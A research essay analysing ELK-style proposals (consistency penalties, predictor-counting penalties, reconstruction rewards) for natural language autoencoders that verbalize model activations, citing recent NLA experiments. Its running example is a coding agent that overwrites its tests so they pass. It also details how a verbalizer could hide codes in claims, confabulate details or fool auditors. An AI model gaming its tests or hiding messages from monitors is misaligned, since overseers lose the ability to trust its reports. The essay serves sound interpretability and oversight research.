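ARC thinks that consistency checks might work better alongside a time penalty. A human simulator needs more computation if it has to keep each answer consistent with thousands of others than if it treats each input separately. The honest reporter only has to look up the answer, so it is faster than the simulator if consistency is hard enough to fake.

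For verbalizers, this depends on limiting the number of layers or written tokens, because a time penalty doesn't count extra work inside a standard forward pass. It also depends on checks that the verbalizer can't memorize. As with the time penalty alone, ARC would accept a partial success, in which the fastest way to fake consistency is to translate honestly first and then adjust the answer.

ARC also suggests using consistency to shorten the translator's description. The reporter would store a few facts, such as that diamonds are hard, sparkly and rare, and search the predictor for something that fits them, much as a translator in the Game of Life could search for an object by its behavior.

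Contrast-consistent search works like this on a very small scale. It specifies only that "yes" and "no" are opposites, then searches for a direction that fits. Adding more facts would rule out most irrelevant directions. For overwritten tests, the trainers might specify that overwriting makes later tests pass and that the tests stay overwritten until someone restores the files. But a reader's belief that the tests are intact can satisfy a similar list of facts about intact tests, so the search could still find the human simulator. ARC concedes that ruling out the simulator is the main difficulty, and that there may be no short description that does so.

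### What the counterexample means for verbalizers

The inconsistency penalty fails in the worst case for verbalizers, as it does for ARC's reporter. As with the complexity penalty, the breaker chooses a target that represents overwritten tests in an extremely complicated way, so honest translation takes a lot of computation. A verbalizer that recovers the transcript and knows how often tests pass after a rebuild can remove the suspicious correlations without doing that computation. The breaker still has to assume that no set of checks would make cheating slower than translating, which ARC hasn't shown.

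For current models, checks on wording and negation are easy to run and would probably make verbalizers easier to use, but there is little reason to expect them to favor honest reading. Correlations across inputs are more promising, and researchers could test them with a coding agent trained to overwrite its tests after some harmless-looking step. They would know the truth about every session and could compare a text inverter with a trained verbalizer. In a hundred sessions with the percentages above, independent answers given at the same rates as the simulator's should overlap about six times, while the simulator's would usually never overlap.

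## Requiring answers that identify the activation

Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers with each other. Another approach is to test how much the answers depend on the particular predictor. ARC proposed penalizing a reporter that would work equally well with many other predictors. Entrants to its contest proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second model, for example by letting it guess the predictor's activations. NLA training closely resembles the contest proposal, so NLA experiments provide evidence about how that proposal works in practice.

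### Counting the predictors that fit

ARC compares the direct translator to a dictionary. To tell whether a diamond is in the room, the translator might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. This works only if those variables mean what the translator assumes, so a small change to the predictor can turn the translator's answers into gibberish. The human simulator reads only the variables that hold the video, so it gives sensible answers with any predictor that stores the video in the same way.

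ARC therefore adds a penalty of roughly

$$R(r) = \log N(r),$$

where $N(r)$ is the number of predictors that reporter $r$ works well with. A reporter works well with a predictor if its answers look plausible to a person who sees that predictor's footage. ARC combines this with a penalty on complexity or computation time.

Nobody can count predictors directly, so ARC's algorithm measures how easy it is to find a simpler one that would do. Let $\theta_P$ be the real predictor's weights, $\theta_r$ the reporter's weights, and $C(\theta, r)$ the implausibility of the reporter's answers when it is attached to a predictor with weights $\theta$. Starting from $\theta_P$, gradient descent looks for the weights $\theta_{\text{alt}}$ that minimize

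$$L(\theta) = C(\theta, r) + \lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The penalty is then

$$R(r) = L(\theta_P) - L(\theta_{\text{alt}}) + \lVert\theta_r\rVert^2.$$

If the reporter's answers would still look plausible with a much simpler predictor, the gap between the first two terms is large. The human simulator should have a large gap, since it needs only believable footage. To save time, ARC would train the alternative predictor alongside the real one instead of starting a new search at every step. The plausibility check also has to cover the probabilities that the alternative predictor assigns to various events. Otherwise the search can settle on a predictor that predicts with certainty that nothing interesting ever happens, which would make almost any reporter look plausible.

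### A simulator that recognizes its predictor

ARC's counterexample is a human simulator that has memorized its predictor. It checks whether it is attached to that predictor. If so, it answers as a human would, and otherwise it outputs nonsense. It works with only one predictor, so its gap is zero, and the check takes little extra computation.

The memorized description takes up space in the reporter's weights, so the proposal might still work when the predictor is complicated. In the invented example below, each total is the reporter's own complexity plus its gap.

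| Reporter | Predictor of complexity 100 | Predictor of complexity 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 30 + 10 = 40 | 30 + 1 = 31 |
| Human simulator | 15 + 80 = 95 | 15 + 8 = 23 |
| Memorizing simulator | 115 + 0 = 115 | 25 + 0 = 25 |

The translator wins in the first column but loses in the second. A predictor that models the world as atoms could be an example of the second case, because a few laws cover all the atoms but translation is still hard.

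Two contest entries tried to close this gap by also penalizing any reporter that is easy to convert into one that works with many predictors. The Alignment Research Center responded with a scrambled version of the memorizing simulator. Converting this version is as hard as learning a human simulator from scratch.

This trick works for a verbalizer even when the target model isn't simple. The verbalizer usually starts as a copy of the target, so it has the target memorized before training, and a penalty on distance from the starting weights doesn't count that memorization. In the first column, the memorizing simulator's 115 would fall to about 15. The translator's figure would fall too, but it would still have a gap of 10 that the memorizing simulator avoids.

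To recognize its target, the verbalizer could recover the input text, run its inherited layers on that text, and compare the result with the activation it received. A simpler test would probably be enough. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that linear probes fitted to a small model fell to nearly chance accuracy within 1,500 steps of further training, although a simple change of coordinates still recovered the information. If activations move that much, a verbalizer could probably distinguish one version of a model from another by checking a few directions.

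The same result undermines the idea behind the penalty. ARC's human simulator works with many predictors because the video is always in the same place. A text inverter doesn't transfer this way, because each language model encodes words in its own coordinates. In Dingeto's experiments, probes moved between copies of a model trained from different random seeds performed at chance for all six pairs. An inverter can therefore be very specific to its target without reading any of the target's beliefs.

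The penalty also discourages verbalizers from working on models they weren't trained on, an ability auditors want. Karvonen's oracles were trained to read an ordinary Gemma model and could then read secrets in fine-tuned copies of it. An honest verbalizer that transfers in this way works with many target models, so it would incur the penalty. The counterexample therefore holds in the worst case, more easily than it did for ARC, and the penalty would probably do harm with current models. Nobody seems to have tried it on a verbalizer. The existing oracles' success on fine-tuned models at least shows that they don't give nonsense answers whenever the target changes.

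### Making a second model depend on the answers

One prize-winning contest entry splits the predictor into two halves. The first half receives the start of the video and acts as the reporter. The second half has to predict the rest of the video without the start, so it has to send questions to the reporter. Some of the training questions have human labels, meant to keep the answers in ordinary language.

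A human simulator would be a poor source for the second half because it leaves out everything a human would miss. As long as some training videos are hard to predict without superhuman understanding, the honest reporter should lead to better predictions. But the entry's counterexamples include a second half that simply asks what the input was, and a reporter that hides information in its answers in a form no human can read.

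The Alignment Research Center focused on the information a reporter can hide in its answers. It can encode a great deal in its choice of words without changing what an answer means. Trainers can limit this by rewording the answers or allowing only a few possible ones. In the harder counterexample, the reporter encodes information in what the answer claims. Nobody watching the vault can check what is happening on the dark side of the moon, so the reporter can make any claim about it and use that claim as a signal. Avoiding irrelevant questions doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can tell from the footage whether someone has tampered with the camera either. The reporter could also use "yes" and "no" answers to that question as code.

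Most entries in this family trained the second model to guess the predictor's activations. An NLA does the same, with the verbalizer as the reporter and the reconstructor as the second model. The main difference from the two-halves entry is that the target model is frozen and never has to rely on the descriptions.

### How NLA training works

An ordinary autoencoder squeezes its input into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it from them. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts it, an English description takes the place of that compressed code. The verbalizer writes a description $z$ of an activation $h$, and the reconstructor turns $z$ back into an activation, $\text{AR}(z)$. The reconstructor is a copy of the target cut off at the layer the activation came from, plus a learned linear map. Both parts train to reduce

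$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2.$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. Training goes as follows:

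1. In the warm start, the verbalizer learns to produce Claude Opus 4.5's summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.
2. The verbalizer then writes several descriptions of each new activation. Reinforcement learning makes the ones that reconstruct it best more likely.
3. On the same descriptions, the reconstructor takes an ordinary training step toward the correct activation.
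4. A KL penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to what it was after the warm start.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and FVE rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. The Claude NLAs ended with FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs.

Nothing in $\mathcal{L}$ requires the description to be true, or even in English. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers gradually began producing garbled text while their FVE kept rising.

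### Codes in the wording and codes in the content

To look for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the descriptions and measured how much FVE fell. Paraphrasing, shuffling the bullet points and translating into French each caused only a small drop, and the drop didn't grow during training. Removing contradictions or cutting the text to two or three sentences caused a large drop, but those edits remove information a reader could have used. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* also found that rewriting had little effect on a released NLA. When an unrelated model rewrote a description, the reconstruction moved only 2.1% of the way toward the description of a different activation.

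These tests are good at finding codes in the wording, but none of the three rewrites would detect ARC's harder counterexample. Suppose the reconstructor has learned to treat the name "Scott" as a sign that a list is about to end. A paraphrase still contains "Scott", and so does the French translation.

Dingeto found codes of this kind in small NLAs trained on template stories where the truth of every statement was known. They appeared in all five standard training runs. In one, the NLA used a statement about something the target hadn't read yet, so the statement couldn't have been describing the activation. When Dingeto swapped in a reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output, the share of coded statements that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements stayed useful. This swap seems a better test than paraphrasing, but Dingeto's codes come from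 toy models, and no one has demonstrated anything comparable for a large NLA.

### Repeating the input

The other way to cheat is to copy the original text. The activation came from running that text through the target's early layers, and the reconstructor is built from those same layers, so the text itself ought to be close to the best possible description. Chalnev makes this argument in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, a March 2026 report on a method he developed independently that is nearly the same as an NLA.

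Descriptions are limited to 500 tokens, so the verbalizer can't copy a long input in full, though the limit would matter less for an activation that depends mostly on the last few sentences. The bigger obstacle to copying is probably that the verbalizer receives only one activation, which wasn't enough for Li and colleagues' inverter.

The verbalizer can guess at a similar text. In one of Chalnev's examples, the target's input is about Alice giving apples to Bob, and the verbalizer's description is about Sarah giving away marbles. He concludes that the training rewards guessing the context rather than describing what the activation means.

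The reconstructor's abilities make this worse. Suppose a coding agent has rebuilt the project's cache and the target model has inferred that this overwrote the tests. The verbalizer could write only that the agent rebuilt the cache and the tests passed. Because the reconstructor is a copy of the target, it can infer that the tests were overwritten and include this in the activation it produces. The reconstruction would then be accurate, but the auditor would have learned only what was already in the transcript. ARC thought the contest proposal was most plausible when the second model had limited computing ability, whereas an NLA gives the reconstructor all the layers the target used.

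Chalnev's arithmetic test fits this explanation. He gave Qwen3-8B problems such as "4 * 7 =" and had a verbalizer describe the activation just before the answer. For two-digit answers, a linear probe could always read the first digit from the activation, but none of the 50 descriptions gave the right answer. A reconstructor that can multiply would only have needed the description to convey the problem. However, the descriptions mostly offered the same few numbers whatever the problem was, so the verbalizer may just have been bad at reading numbers.

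### Why a false sentence costs so little

The descriptions also contain many false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than specific details, and that false details were usually related to the truth, such as a description that named the correct Korean dynasty but the wrong source. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

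A simplified calculation shows why training doesn't remove them. Suppose the text's theme accounts for 60% of an activation's variance, ten specific details account for 1% each, and the remaining 30% can't be described in words. A perfect description has an FVE of 0.70. Leaving out one detail lowers this to 0.69. Getting one wrong instead lowers it to 0.68 if the reconstructor uses the false detail, because the reconstruction then lacks the right component and includes a wrong one.

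But the reconstructor trains on the verbalizer's output and learns how far to trust it. If details of some kind are right only a fraction $q$ of the time, the reconstructor does best by adding only a fraction $q$ of the corresponding component. With $q = 0.1$, the effects on FVE compared with leaving the detail out are

$$\text{right: } 0.01\,(1 - 0.9^2) = +0.0019, \qquad \text{wrong: } -0.01 \times 0.1^2 = -0.0001.$$

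On average, guessing gains $0.1 \times 0.0019 - 0.9 \times 0.0001 = 0.0001$. For a detail worth $v$ and a guess that is right with probability $q$, the average gain is $vq^2$, which is positive however small $q$ is, as long as it isn't zero. A verbalizer that can't read a name therefore scores slightly better by making one up than by leaving it out.

The claim-deletion experiment is roughly consistent with this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed claims one at a time and found that removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones. Removing a false but related claim hurt more than removing an unrelated one, as we would expect if naming the wrong king still gives the reconstructor some information about the dynasty. The pattern was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

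*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tested the reconstructor as a judge. The reconstructor ranked the NLA's description above descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim replaced by a false one, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time, about one and a half standard errors above chance. This second test had only 35 comparisons, and the originals may have contained false claims too.

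Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims from a released Qwen NLA one at a time, and only about 2% of the changes clearly affected reconstruction. This is a lower bound, because the method also missed most topics known to be in the activation. A 2026 LessWrong post, *Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward*, seems to find the opposite. Replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in a description lowered FVE by 0.219, compared with 0.072 for replacing the themes. The two results are compatible if many small effects add up. About 90% of the details were unsupported by the text, so the post concludes that false details carry most of the information, but the supported 10% could be responsible for much of the drop.

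More training may increase the number of false claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved. This differs from the flat rate in the Claude NLAs, which could be due to the models, the judges or how each team counted.

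### Repairing the reward

The LessWrong post tries the most direct repair, adding a score for the share of names and numbers in a description that also appear in the input text. Over 800 further training steps on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, this score rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while FVE barely changed, from 0.413 to 0.419. So the false details weren't necessary for reconstruction.

The new reward also encourages copying, since a description made entirely of names from the prompt gets a perfect score. In the reward-model audit, it would have counted a mention of the Oxford study as an error when the conversation was about omelettes.

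Lek and colleagues change the reconstruction task instead. They prove that the usual loss depends only on the average of the activations that fit a description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so it doesn't improve the reconstructor's best guess and the verbalizer gets no reward. Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the word "horizontal" helps because it rules out "up".

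The descriptions stayed about as useful for answering questions about the text and the model's behavior, and fewer of their claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text:

| Target model | Released NLA | Retrained NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | none released | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Most claims are still unsupported. The judge checks claims only against the text, so a correct claim about a belief that the text doesn't reveal would count as unsupported. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't guarantee descriptions are faithful to the model's workings.

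Dingeto first tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that affect reconstruction. The score went up because the verbalizer merged and rearranged its sentences, and an independent audit found no improvement. His alternative, RECAP, trains the target model. Small linear classifiers attached to one layer have to predict chosen facts, and the target trains to make those facts easy to read as well as to predict text:

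$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{facts}}.$$

In the template stories, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, 44% of the words that the verbalizer reported as being in the text were actually there, up from 6%. A separate probe did much better than the verbalizer, so Dingeto recommends using probes to check verbalizers' output.

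RECAP is closer than an NLA to the two-halves contest entry, since it changes the predictor to make it easier to report on. But it needs the right answers for the chosen facts. If people had labelled the vault's footage, the target could learn to store in a convenient place what a person would believe about the diamond. The target may also store a fact without using it. Dingeto found that altering the stored facts hardly changed the model's behavior.

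*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* suggests rewarding descriptions that help a judge pick a true account over similar false ones. This would correct the weakness in the 35 comparisons, but someone has to know which account is true. The paper could label only claims about the conversation, and it acknowledges that labelling claims about the model's hidden state would require solving ELK first.

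### Truth about the input or about the model

None of these repairs directly rewards true statements about what the target believes. The fact-checking reward compares the description with the input. RECAP and the proposed comparison of accounts depend on labels, and so far the labels have described only the input.

Reconstruction, in its original form or in Flow-NLA, is the only signal that depends on the target's actual state. If two models read the same text and one has a secret, their activations differ, and a description that mentions the secret can improve the reconstruction. But the reward may be tiny, since a belief that accounts for 0.5% of the variance can add at most 0.005 to FVE. The LessWrong post on NLA confabulation also found that about 95% of the improvement during training came from outside the small part of the activation that the Jacobian lens can put into words.

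The reward disappears if the reconstructor can supply the belief on its own. For a model with a planted secret, developers could prevent this by building the reconstructor from the version without the secret, though nobody seems to have tested this. A description of the prompt would then no longer be enough to rebuild the activation, so the verbalizer would have to convey the secret somehow. The developers would need to swap in other reconstructors to make sure that it did so in plain words. For beliefs the target formed in its original training, there is no earlier version to use.

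ARC's counterexample to the contest proposal holds for NLAs in the worst case. The breaker can choose a target whose activations the reconstructor can rebuild from an innocent account of the transcript, or let the verbalizer signal the tampering through false details no auditor would think to question. With current models, codes in the wording seem unlikely as long as developers keep the warm start and the KL penalty, and a single activation doesn't allow much word-for-word copying. NLAs can also name secret words that aren't in the prompt, so they do more than guess from the text. But a high FVE is almost no evidence that any particular sentence is true. According to the LessWrong post, another researcher found that a language model given only the text could write descriptions that reconstructed the activation about as well as a real verbalizer's.
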